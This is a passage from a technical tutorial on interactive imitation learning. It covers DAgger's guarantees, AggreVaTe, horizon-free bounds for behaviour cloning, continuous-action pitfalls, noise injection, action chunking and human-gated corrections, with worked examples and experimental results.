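In the corridor, the best fixed table is $\hat\pi_4$'s. In the states of round 2, it would have made one mistake, while $\hat\pi_2$ made three. In the states of round 3, it would have made two, while $\hat\pi_3$ made five. The total regret is therefore five mistakes. It stays at five because DAgger uses the best table in every later round, so the average regret over 50 rounds is a tenth of a mistake per run.

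The rest of the proof is short. Since $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is the model's error rate in its own states, and the smallest of several numbers can't exceed their average,

$$\min_i\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)]\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;=\;\epsilon_N+\gamma_N.$$

At least one of the models must therefore have an error rate of at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$ in its own states. Putting this into the recoverability bound gives

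$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+uT(\epsilon_N+\gamma_N).$$

Retraining on all past data amounts to always using the model that would have done best so far, a strategy called Follow-the-Leader. If the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola), the strategy's average regret over $N$ rounds falls roughly as $1/N$. The term $uT\gamma_N$ then shrinks to a constant once $N$ is of order $uT$, up to logarithmic factors.

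The most important condition is that one model can fit all the aggregated labels, because otherwise $\epsilon_N$ is large. If the best available model gets 5% of them wrong, then with $u=3$ and $T=100$ the bound stays at 15 however many rounds we run. This condition is harder to meet than in behaviour cloning. A small network may copy a driver well in the middle of the road but be unable to also fit the labels from the verge and the ditch. A model may also be unable to fit the labels if the supervisor uses information that the model doesn't receive.

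The learning method must also have no regret, and the usual proof relies on strong convexity, which neural networks generally lack. Counting mistakes doesn't give a convex loss either. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) construct tasks for this case in which no available model can copy the supervisor perfectly. Whichever model the learner picks, its own actions lead to states where it is wrong, while some other fixed model would have done much better in hindsight. The total regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the learner picks its models at random. Li and Zhang restore the guarantee by drawing a new model at every step of the run, which brings back the kind of mixture that DAgger had replaced.

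If the supervisor takes some of the steps during data collection, the visited states are not quite those the model would reach on its own. Even if the supervisor takes each step with probability only $\beta=0.01$, it acts at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. The guarantee therefore requires the average of $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_N$ to go to zero.

The argument so far assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the basic proof requires on the order of $T^2$ rounds to control the sampling error, though Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would reduce this to about $T$.

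### Labelling the cost of an action

DAgger trains the model to agree with the supervisor, which can be the wrong aim. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a road beside a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the supervisor's label is always "straight ahead", which is very easy to copy. Over 100 steps, a model that drives off the cliff at the first step and then agrees with the supervisor has an error rate of 1%, while a model that stays on the road but makes ten harmless steering errors has an error rate of 10%. The first model would therefore score better under DAgger. The bound accounts for this through $u$, which is huge next to a cliff, but the training loss does not include $u$.

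Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), asks how much an action costs. It has the same outer loop as DAgger, but it collects each training example in this way:

1. Pick a step $t$ at random from 1 to $T$.
2. Let the current model run until just before step $t$, optionally with some help from the supervisor.
3. In the state $s$ that it has reached, try an action $a$, for instance one chosen at random.
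4. Let the supervisor finish the run, and add up the cost $\hat Q$ from step $t$ to the end.
5. Store $(s,t,a,\hat Q)$.

The model then learns to choose actions with a low cost. One simple way to do this is to train a network to predict $\hat Q$ from the state, the step and the action, and then take the action with the lowest prediction. Driving off the cliff now has a cost close to 100, while a harmless steering error has a cost near 0. The factor $u$, which bounded how much a single mistake could add to the total cost, drops out of the guarantee because the training data now measure that increase directly.

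AggreVaTe's examples take more work to collect than DAgger's. A DAgger run of 100 steps yields 100 labels, but an AggreVaTe run yields one cost for one action, and the supervisor has to take control in whatever state the model has reached. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that simple implementations of such methods need a state reset and a supervisor demonstration for every time step. Resetting the state is easy for a program that tags sentences but harder for a physical car.

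AggreVaTe can also fail when the supervisor is much better than any model that training could produce. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The supervisor can drive the short road safely, so the measured cost of turning onto it is low. The model learns to turn onto it too, and then falls off because it can't drive as precisely as the supervisor. A model that takes the safe road may exist, but AggreVaTe won't find it because the algorithm calculates every cost as if the supervisor will drive the rest of the way.

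SEARN's costs do not have this flaw in principle, because the current mixture finishes each run. But SEARN's users often let the supervisor finish instead, which takes less computation. Ross and Bagnell's analysis gives a justification for this shortcut.

### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with SMILe in the kart-racing game *Super Tux Kart*. The kart drove at a fixed speed on a track floating in space, and a linear model computed the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round was one lap and produced about 1,000 labels. DAgger's $\beta$ fell to zero after the first round, and SMILe used $\alpha=0.1$.

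DAgger stopped the falls after 15 rounds, or about 50 minutes of driving. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Ross and colleagues blame this partly on SMILe's random choices. The shares calculated above support this explanation, since the behaviour clone would have made about 110 of the decisions in a lap of 1,000.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the model decided five times a second which of four buttons to press. The score was the average distance Mario covered before he died, ran out of time or finished the stage. A stage was about 4,250 units long. Each method ran for 20 rounds with 5,000 labels per round. DAgger scored 3,030 when $\beta$ halved every round and 2,980 when $\beta$ dropped to zero after the first round.

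Ross and colleagues suggest that the early rounds in which Mario was stuck may explain this gap. A completed stage gave about 150 labels, but a run in which Mario stayed stuck until the 60-second limit would give up to 300, most of them nearly identical. When the supervisor took some of the steps, it freed Mario, and the run went on to more varied states. This explanation is plausible, but the gap is weak evidence that gradual decay is better, because it is only about 1% of a stage and 3,030 was the best result from nine decay rates. The slowest decay, which multiplied $\beta$ by 0.9 each round, clearly did worse. In round 20 the supervisor was still taking about 14% of the steps, and the score was still rising.

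Extra demonstrations had not helped in either game because the supervisor rarely reached the edge of the track or the spot right beside an obstacle. The model reached those states in its own runs as soon as it began to fail.

DAgger also beat SEARN in *Mario* at all ten values of $\alpha$ that Ross and colleagues tried. At $\alpha=1$, SEARN replaces its old rule every round with one trained only on the newest data, and its performance was unstable. The same setting worked well on handwriting recognition, where the model's previous output is only a small part of its input.

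### Choices when running DAgger

The theory requires more rounds for longer runs, but most of the benefit can come much sooner. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports a retrieval robot's success rate after each round.

| Training data | Total labels | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26,373 | 66.7% | |
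| After round 1 | 57,125 | 87.1% | 20.4 points |
| After round 2 | 84,429 | 89.0% | 2.0 points |
| After round 3 | 111,555 | 90.7% | 1.7 points |

The confidence intervals for the last two gains both include zero, although those rounds together used more than 54,000 labels. A developer could reasonably stop when a round brings no clear gain, but that might be too early. In the corridor example, the model got worse in one round because it had started to reach new states, and the next round fixed the problem.

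Neighbouring states in a run are often similar, and a model retrained only after a whole run is labelled may repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) therefore propose Stagger, which labels only one randomly chosen state per run and updates the model immediately. They argue that labelling whole runs can increase the number of labels the theory requires by a factor of $T$.

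Li and Zhang compared Stagger with behaviour cloning on four simulated robot-control tasks with runs of 1,000 steps. With half as many labels, Stagger matched or beat cloning on several tasks, though its advantage was smaller on the easier ones. The saving disappears if a label on the model's states costs much more than a step of demonstration. They also describe a version that starts from existing demonstrations, and prove that its guarantee is not much worse than the guarantee for either source of data alone.

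Updating after every label requires a supervisor who is always available and a model that takes little compute to retrain, but human labellers usually work in batches. Li and Zhang's 2022 paper shows that larger batches need not increase the total number of labels. Two of their algorithms need on the order of $1/\eta^2$ labels to reach an average regret of $\eta$, but one needs about $1/\eta^2$ rounds of labelling and the other only about $1/\eta$. For $\eta=0.01$, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 rounds versus 100. A developer can reduce the number of labels by requesting them only for selected states.

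Dropping $\beta$, the supervisor's share of control, to zero after the first round is a sensible default, since it leaves nothing to tune and came within 2% of the best score in *Mario*. A gradual decay is worth trying if early runs get stuck or would damage equipment. The idea is still in use. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* describes the same mixture of supervisor and model for language-model agents.

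Training each new model on the labels from all earlier rounds makes successive models more stable. Suppose a model driving a kart has learned to stay away from the edge of the track. Its next runs contain no states near the edge, and a model trained on those runs alone may be unable to recover there. But the old data also include states that only the early, incompetent models visited, and a small network may waste capacity on them.

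*VLX-Go* (2026) trains a robot to follow a moving target. It adds each round's filtered data to the data from earlier rounds, but limits relabelled samples to 20% of the training set, giving priority to those from the latest model. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) keeps the states recorded in old runs and relabels them with actions from a later model trained on human corrections. This saves the supervisor's time, but any mistake that the later model still makes becomes a training target.

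**Which model to return.** The guarantee is only that some model in the sequence is good, and that model may not be the last. Developers often return the last model because it was trained on the most data, but *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) gives an example in which AggreVaTe's models get worse every round.

The task has two steps and starts in state 0. The model must use the same number $x$ as its action at both steps, and its first action takes it to state $10x$. The cost is the squared difference between the second action and the second state, which is $(10x-x)^2=81x^2$, so the best choice is $x=0$. The supervisor always chooses the action equal to the current state. The first action adds nothing to the measured cost, because the supervisor can match any state that results.

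Suppose training starts at $x=1$. The run reaches state 10, the supervisor's action there is 10, and the next model is $x=10$. That model reaches state 100. The best fit to 10 and 100 is their average, so the next model is $x=55$. It reaches state 550, and averaging 10, 100 and 550 gives $x=220$. Over these four models, the loss rises from 81 to 8,100, then to about 245,000 and 3.9 million. Each new model fits all the earlier data as well as possible, but it moves its own next state even further away.

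Whether this happens depends on a ratio: how strongly the gradient of the training loss changes when a different model collects the data, divided by how sharply the loss curves. The models converge if the ratio is below 1, but in the example it is 10. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) shows that when DAgger meets this condition, each model comes close, on average, to the best possible one for the states it visits. When the ratio is too high, Cheng and Boots recommend regularisation, an added penalty that stabilises the sequence of models.

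Nobody knows this ratio for a large neural network, so it is safer to save the model from every round and compare them in fresh runs. A low error on the pooled labels isn't enough to identify the best model, because most of the labeled states came from other models. In Cheng and Boots's example, fresh runs would show that the first model was the best of the four. If such tests are too expensive, a developer can pick a round at random and use its model for the whole run. The guarantee then holds on average over the random choice, whereas for the last model it holds only if the visited states stabilize over the rounds.

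## When demonstrations alone are enough

Every round of relabelling requires more work from the supervisor. The main argument for doing it has been the worst-case bound for behaviour cloning, $T^2\epsilon$. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs doesn't grow with the length of the run.

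### A bound without the horizon

The result concerns models trained with the log loss, the logarithmic loss that behaviour cloning normally uses for a choice from a finite list, such as the next token. The same parameters must choose the action at every step, and some setting of those parameters must reproduce the supervisor exactly. For now, suppose also that the supervisor always acts the same way in the same state. If the total cost of a run lies between 0 and $R$, there are $|\Pi|$ possible models and the developer has $n$ demonstrations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

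$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Suppose the model has 1,000 yes-or-no parameters and we want 95% confidence of coming within a tenth of $R$. The formula then gives about 56,000 demonstrations, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000. Such bounds are too loose to plan a project around, but it is useful to know that the number doesn't grow with the length of the run.

The bound can still depend on the horizon $T$ through $R$. If a grader marks a whole solution right or wrong, $R$ is 1 however long the solution is. If a van is penalised for every step it spends off the road, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. Before this result, only relabelling methods had a guarantee this strong for models in general.

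### Counting spoiled runs instead of wrong steps

The older proof adds up the error rates at separate steps. Foster and colleagues work with $\rho$, the probability that the model disagrees with the supervisor at least once in a run. As in the older proof, the two share the same states until they first disagree, so $\rho$ is the same whoever is driving. A run with no disagreement costs nothing extra, and any other run costs at most $R$ extra. Therefore

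$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;R\rho.$$

The older proof in effect replaces $\rho$ with $T\epsilon$, which can be a large overestimate. Take two models that each err in 1% of the supervisor's states over runs of 100 steps, with $R=100$. The first errs once in every run, while the second errs at every step of one run in a hundred and in no other run. The old bound is 100 for both, but $R\rho$ is 100 for the first model and 1 for the second.

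Demonstrations quickly rule out models of the first kind. A model that disagrees with the supervisor somewhere in a fraction $\rho$ of runs has a probability of $(1-\rho)^n\le e^{-\rho n}$ of matching all $n$ demonstrations. The probability that any of the $|\Pi|$ models with a rate above $r$ gets through is then at most $|\Pi|e^{-rn}$, which equals $\delta$ when

$$r=\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

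The length of a run never enters, because each demonstration counts as one example however long it is.

This argument requires a model that fits every demonstration perfectly. Using the log loss extends it to imperfect fits and to models that choose at random. The log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the whole run, so training estimates how likely whole runs are. The theorem tolerates a small excess in the loss per run, but if the loss on a training curve is too high by a fixed amount per step, the excess per run grows with $T$, and so does the bound.

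### Testing it on walking, games and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks whose length they could vary. The supervisor was a neural network, and the clone had the same architecture but started from new random weights, so some setting of its weights would match the supervisor exactly. They scaled the rewards so that the supervisor's average total reward was at most 1 at every length.

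In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks by moving its joints, the clone's shortfall in reward was about the same for runs of 50 steps and runs of 500. In the Atari game *Beamrider*, the shortfall shrank slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more labels.

With text, by contrast, the clone failed more often when it had more to write. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had to close a string of brackets in the correct order, and failures rose with the number of brackets it had to write. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder. The supervisor's weights grew with the length of the string, which they take as a rough sign that a longer string needs a more complex model. That fits the theorem, since a richer class has a larger $|\Pi|$, but it also limits the theorem's practical use, because longer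 texts are often harder.

The set-up was generous to cloning, too. Few developers have a supervisor with exactly the same architecture as their model.

### What relabelling can still add

Relabelling has no general advantage under these conditions. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states and two actions on which every method has a loss of at least order $T/n$, even if it can ask for labels on its own states and every mistake is easy to repair. The advantage returns if each step has its own parameters, as in forward training. Then $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, and cloning again has a loss of order $T^2/n$ when every step can add to the loss. Almost all current systems share parameters across steps, so this exception matters little.

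A supervisor that chooses at random is harder to copy. The error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If loss is measured at every step, the worst case again requires on the order of $T^2$ demonstrations, with or without relabelling.

Relabelling can also let a model avoid learning a difficult part of the supervisor's behaviour. Suppose a driver picks one of 50 toll lanes by a complicated rule, and all the lanes lead back to the same road. A clone has to learn the rule, because it has no labels for merging from a lane the driver would not have chosen. A model trained with relabelling can pick any lane and learn to merge from there. Foster and colleagues prove that in a two-step task of this kind, the reduction in data needed can be arbitrarily large, though they call their example somewhat contrived.

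These comparisons all count runs, and the result can be quite different if the supervisor charges by the label. When every step can add to the loss, cloning from $n$ demonstrations has a loss of order $T\log|\Pi|/n$ and uses $nT$ labels, so $m$ labels give a loss of order $T^2\log|\Pi|/m$. Li and Zhang's Stagger, which labels one random state per run, has a loss of order $uT\log|\Pi|/m$, where $u$ is the recoverability. With $T=1{,}000$ and $u=3$, relabelling is cheaper unless a label on one of the model's own states costs more than about 330 times as much as a step of demonstration. This estimate ignores constants and assumes that running the model is nearly free. The saving in Li and Zhang's experiments was far smaller.

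### When the model can't match the supervisor

A small model may be unable to reproduce a large one, and a model that reads only the latest camera image can't copy a driver who remembers the last road sign. In such cases, which statisticians call misspecification, the class of possible models doesn't contain the supervisor, and adding more demonstrations doesn't change that.

Suppose training selects one of two imperfect models. Each writes texts of 1,000 tokens, and every position has exactly one correct token. Model A is perfect on 99.9% of prompts, but on the rest it guesses between two tokens at every position. Model B gives the correct token a probability of 99.95% at every position on every prompt.

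| | Average log loss per text | Average wrong tokens per text | Texts with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.5 | 39% |

Training with the log loss selects B, even with unlimited data, although A is far better for anyone who needs a flawless text.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that this can happen at any length. They use the squared Hellinger distance between the model's and the supervisor's distributions over texts, which is 0 if both write every text with the same probability and 2 if they have no text in common. In the example, it is about 0.002 for A and 0.44 for B. If the best available model is at squared distance $\varepsilon^2$, ordinary training can return one at squared distance of order $T\varepsilon^2$, up to a constant ceiling. The result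 can be even worse when some models give a correct token almost no probability.

Rohatgi and colleagues improve the worst case with a modified loss that uses the supervisor's token probabilities, but a factor of about $T$ remains. They prove that no method that sums a loss over tokens can do better, including methods that use the relabelling losses. The table shows why, since models A and B have the same average number of wrong tokens and a sum over tokens doesn't show that A's mistakes all fall in a few texts. Another estimator avoids the factor, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

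Relabelling may still be worthwhile for a model that is too weak to match the supervisor, because the Hellinger distance doesn't account for recovery from errors. It treats two texts as entirely different if one token differs, even though some errors can be corrected, as when a driver steers back after a slip. If the best available model has an error rate of $\epsilon$, the bound for cloning is of order $RT\epsilon$, while DAgger's is $uT\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the best error rate on the pooled labels. DAgger has the better guarantee when $u$ is much smaller than $R$, provided the weak model can also fit the labels for the extra states.

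### Continuous actions

Steering angles and other real-valued actions almost never match the supervisor's exactly, so $\rho$ is 1 and the bound $R\rho$ guarantees nothing.

The worst-case error is larger than $T^2\epsilon$. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error in use can exceed the error on the supervisor's states by a factor that grows exponentially with $T$. This can happen even if the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any small push dies away exponentially, both when nobody steers the system and when the supervisor does.

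A model can make a stable system unstable by reacting wrongly. Suppose a van has a lane-keeping device that shrinks its sideways deviation $x$ by 10% per step if nobody steers. The cloned model adds a correction of $0.2x$, but in the wrong direction:

$$x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+0.2x_t=1.1x_t.$$

A deviation of one millimetre grows to about 14 metres in 100 steps. Demonstrations from the exact centre of the lane can't show the fault, because the correction there is zero.

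In this example the model could stay safe by not steering at all. Simchowitz and colleagues rule out that option in their proof by using two possible systems, each with its own supervisor, where each supervisor would destabilise the other's system. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system is the real one. A model that didn't react would be safe in both systems, but it would copy either supervisor poorly. Any smooth model that copies well must therefore destabilise one of the two systems.

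The theorem covers every training method that uses only demonstrations, provided the resulting model is a smooth function of the current state, with at most some random noise that doesn't depend on the state. More complicated models can be exceptions on stable systems. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better. Random actions eventually beat every learned model because their errors didn't build up. On unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no model type or training method can rule out exponential error growth from demonstrations alone.

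Walker2d has continuous actions too, but Foster and colleagues saw no such growth over 500 steps, so a developer shouldn't assume that continuous actions will cause it. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the supervisor's usual path, which suggests that developers could change how the demonstrations are made.

### Adding noise while the supervisor drives

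The supervisor can visit more states without seeing the model's runs if a program adds a small random push to each of the supervisor's actions before carrying it out. The supervisor responds to the result, and the dataset records the action the supervisor intended, without the push. Although swerving in traffic remains unsafe, this method solves one of Pomerleau's difficulties with deliberate swerving, because the program does the swerving and the labels contain only the corrections.

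The best-known version is DART, which Laskey and colleagues published in 2017. It shapes the noise to resemble the model's own errors. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, give its rule:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\!\top},\qquad \Sigma=\frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma.$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ measures how far and in which directions the model's actions differ from the supervisor's. The second formula keeps the directions and rescales the noise to total $\alpha$ over a run, where $\alpha$ is the developer's guess at the finished model's total squared error. DART repeats this over several rounds, so the supervisor has to come back, but only to give demonstrations.

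Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that one round can be enough. They collect half the demonstrations normally and half with random pushes of size up to $\sigma$, equally strong in all directions. The sum of squared deviations from the supervisor's path is then at most of order $T/\sigma^2$ times the squared error on the training data, so deviations cannot grow exponentially. The guarantee requires that the system and the supervisor respond smoothly to small changes and that the supervisor can recover from small pushes. It holds even if the system would be unstable without the supervisor.

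The mix must include ordinary demonstrations. In a nonlinear system, pushes that average to zero can still shift the average path, so a model trained only on noisy runs may be slightly wrong on the normal route however much data it has. The labels must also record the actions the demonstrator intended, without the added pushes. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that large pushes improved the clone with these clean labels but ruined it when the labels included the pushes. With clean labels, one round of noise did about as well there as DAgger and DART.

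Random pushes during a demonstration produce only states near the supervisor's path. They help a clone that already stays close to that path, but the clone won't learn from them how to recover from larger errors, such as driving into a ditch. Strong pushes can also spoil delicate work, such as threading a needle.

Wang and Kantor's method doesn't require the supervisor to work against noise. It estimates the size of the model's errors from recorded data and simulated runs, shifts the recorded states by that amount, and computes a smooth path back. It reduces the number of supervisor corrections needed but still collects them in rounds, so it doesn't replace relabelling. On a simulated planar arm, cloning succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. Five rounds of corrections raised that to 87.3%, and the added noise raised it to 89.3%. The best noise level fell as the model improved, which makes sense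 because a better model strays less.

### Committing to several actions at once

Many robot models predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before processing the next camera image, a method called action chunking. It needs no extra data, and on a stable system it can stop errors from growing exponentially.

Return to the van whose model steers by $0.2x$ in the wrong direction. Suppose the model expects this steering to shrink the deviation by 20% per step. Its planned actions are then $0.2x$, $0.16x$, $0.128x$ and so on. If it carries out $\ell$ of them without looking, the deviation at the end is

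$$\big(3\times0.9^{\ell}-2\times0.8^{\ell}\big)\,x.$$

For $\ell=1$ this is $1.1x$, as before. The factor multiplying $x$ is below 1 from $\ell=8$ onwards. When the model plans ten actions at a time, a deviation of one millimetre shrinks to 0.16 millimetres after 100 steps, because the planned corrections fade out and the lane-keeping device has time to undo the damage before the model reacts again.

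Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the system is stable without steering and the model's planned actions would be stable in the system as the model predicts it, then action sequences above a modest length keep the total error within a constant factor of the error on demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The model has to carry out the sequence, because predicting ten actions and using only the first doesn't help. On an unstable system the method can fail badly, as it did in HalfCheetah, because errors grow during the sequence before the model observes the state again.

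This may not explain why long sequences succeed in real robots. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that the main reason is that human demonstrators rely on memory. A person may pause for a second before inserting a part. A model that sees only the last two images can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may pause forever. If it commits to a long sequence of actions, it gets past the pause.

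Researchers trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks and varied only the number of actions the policy carried out between observations. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With a scripted supervisor that used no more history than the model could see, a new observation after every action was best or nearly best. On a furniture-assembly task, longer action sequences regained their advantage when the researchers added pauses and other memory-dependent habits to the script.

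The researchers then used the furniture task to test compounding errors directly. If long sequences help mainly by limiting these errors, their advantage should shrink when the training data covers more of the states the model reaches. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless script, the best length was four actions, so compounding errors seemed to matter. Beyond 200 demonstrations, more data made little difference to the best length. Three rounds of corrections on the model's failed runs slightly shortened the best length for the memoryless script and did not noticeably change it for the script with memory.

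This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that longer sequences helped on a tool-hanging task even when the supervisor needed no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small dataset may explain the difference, which is plausible given their own result with 100 demonstrations, the same number used there. When data are plentiful, compounding errors are probably a real but secondary reason to use long sequences, though the direct test covers only one task.

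Giving the model more past images worked better than having it carry out more actions between observations. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, models that received 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-image model. Shorter action sequences also let a robot react to surprises. In a real pill-dispensing task, the best eight-image model succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and the best two-image model in 15. This result also favors more history, but there were too few trials to be conclusive.

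### Learning to repeat the last action

Giving a model more history can teach it to repeat its last action. Suppose a driver's recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver switches between braking and accelerating ten times. Repeating the last action is right in 99% of frames, so the model may learn to do that instead of learning to read the traffic lights, which fill only a few pixels. When such a model drives, it brakes at a red light and keeps braking after the light turns green.

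De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. The model relies on something that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause the supervisor to choose it. According to Zeng and colleagues, most robot models take only one or two images as input because researchers fear causal confusion, although recent architectures and larger datasets have reduced the danger.

Testing on held-out demonstrations does little to reveal the problem, since the rule scores 99% there too. Labels on the states the model itself reaches reveal it immediately. If the light stays green for 200 frames while the model brakes, the supervisor labels each one "accelerate", and the rule gets all 200 wrong. Adding those frames to the original 1,000 lowers the rule's accuracy to 82.5%, while a model that reads the lights can fit every label.

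This is consistent with the log-loss theorem. Repeating the last action gives a low error rate per frame but at least one mistake in every run, so $\rho$ is 1. Enough demonstrations and a near-perfect fit would rule out this policy. In practice, training often stops well before the fit is that good, and it can easily leave errors on ten frames in a thousand.

Relabelling fixes the problem only if the model's input contains what the supervisor is reacting to. In the furniture task, corrections from the script with memory fixed missed insertions, but the robot kept lining up the same part because the right moment to stop depended on earlier steps that weren't in the model's input.

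### Choosing

- If actions come from a finite list, the model is about as capable as the supervisor and each run gets a single score, start with demonstrations and the log loss. Run the model before paying for anything more.
- If the model can't fit the demonstrations, try a larger model or better inputs first. Relabel if it still falls short and its mistakes are repairable.
- For continuous actions on a system that settles by itself, compare several sequence lengths, and try giving the model more history.
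- If the system is unstable, add noise to about half of the demonstrations where that is safe. Where it isn't, relabel in a simulator or under close supervision.
- If the model scores well on demonstrations but freezes or repeats itself in use, relabel those runs.
- If the supervisor is a program or another model that can label single states cheaply, relabel a few states from many runs.

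## Getting usable labels from a supervisor

DAgger treats the supervisor as a function that returns the right action for any state. A planning program comes close to this, but people usually don't, because they steer by watching the effect of their last action. A person labeling a recording never sees what effect their suggested action would have had.

### Labelling a recording

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested how well people supply such labels. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student began by giving 20 demonstrations with a game controller. The student then gave 40 more demonstrations to train one model, and relabelled 40 of a second model's own runs to train that model. Students relabelled the runs in two rounds of 20, watching a video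 at half speed and showing with a mouse how the arm should have moved. The models trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, and the models trained with relabelling succeeded in about 40%.

The researchers considered two possible causes. The models' failed runs had left the arm in places where it had to back out or change direction sharply, which is harder to learn than pushing forward. The labels might also have been inconsistent. To check this, five of the students drove the arm through five more demonstrations each, then tried to reproduce their own actions with the mouse. The correlation between the two sets of actions was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. The students had just driven these runs, so unfamiliar states can't explain the mismatch. The test doesn't separate the effect of labelling afterwards from that of swapping a controller for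 a mouse.

When the supervisor was a program, whether relabelling beat demonstrations depended on the task. Across 100 random grid worlds, relabelling did better with a simple linear model and equally well with a deep decision tree. In another simulation, a linear model had to steer an object to a target. The object was four times heavier in one region, so it needed a different steering rule there. The demonstrations stayed out of that region, and the model trained on them eventually matched the supervisor. With relabelling, the model entered the region, had to fit both rules at once, and never matched the supervisor. Relabelling can therefore do worse even when every label is correct, and this problem and label errors may both have affected the results on the real robot.

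Letting the person act during the run helps little if control switches at random, as it does when DAgger's $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A driver turns the wheel, but the car responds only some of the time. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) liken this to steering with a delay, which tends to make people over-correct. In their driving simulator, the model trained with DAgger became less stable in the later rounds, when the driver had less control. They suspect that the labels had got worse, but didn't measure this directly.

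### Letting the person take over

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the model drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes uninterrupted control, steers back to safety and returns control to the model. The training data consists only of the initial demonstrations and the person's actions during these takeovers.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. All models started from 10,000 demonstration labels and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned model left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger model left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger model did neither. The real-car test was too short to rank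 DAgger and HG-DAgger.

Human takeover has since become common. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, describe the usual practice as training on demonstrations first, then running the robot while a person corrects its errors. They found few applications of this method to robot hands with many fingers. The method needs someone to watch constantly, and it is unsuitable where danger develops faster than a person can react.

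### What the takeovers leave out

Recording only the takeovers can bias the labels. Suppose two situations look identical to the model's camera, but the right action is to go straight in 90% of cases and to turn left in the other 10%. The demonstrations contain 100 such images, 90 labeled "straight" and 10 labeled "left", so the model goes straight.

In each later round, this image comes up 100 times. The person lets the model keep driving 90 times and takes over 10 times, which adds ten "left" labels and no "straight" labels. After nine rounds, the data contain 90 "straight" labels and 100 "left" labels. The retrained model therefore turns left, which is wrong nine times out of ten. If the person had labelled every image, the ratio of "straight" to "left" would have stayed at nine to one.

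This happens because the person decides when to take over based on something the model can't observe. If the model's input included everything the person reacts to, takeovers would change how often each state appears in the data but not its label. Computing the trigger from the model's own input also avoids the problem, because the trigger then gives the same result for any two cases that look the same to the model.

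Takeovers also start late. If a van begins to drift at step 3 and the driver takes the wheel at step 8, the labels show how to get back into the lane but not what the model should have done at steps 3 to 7. The model may learn to drift and recover repeatedly. A developer can counter both problems by collecting labels for a random sample of steps without a takeover and for the few seconds before each takeover. People would have to label these steps from a recording, which introduces inconsistency. Counting every step without a takeover as correct would take less work, but it would also count the drift at steps 3 to 7 as correct.

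### Letting a program call for help

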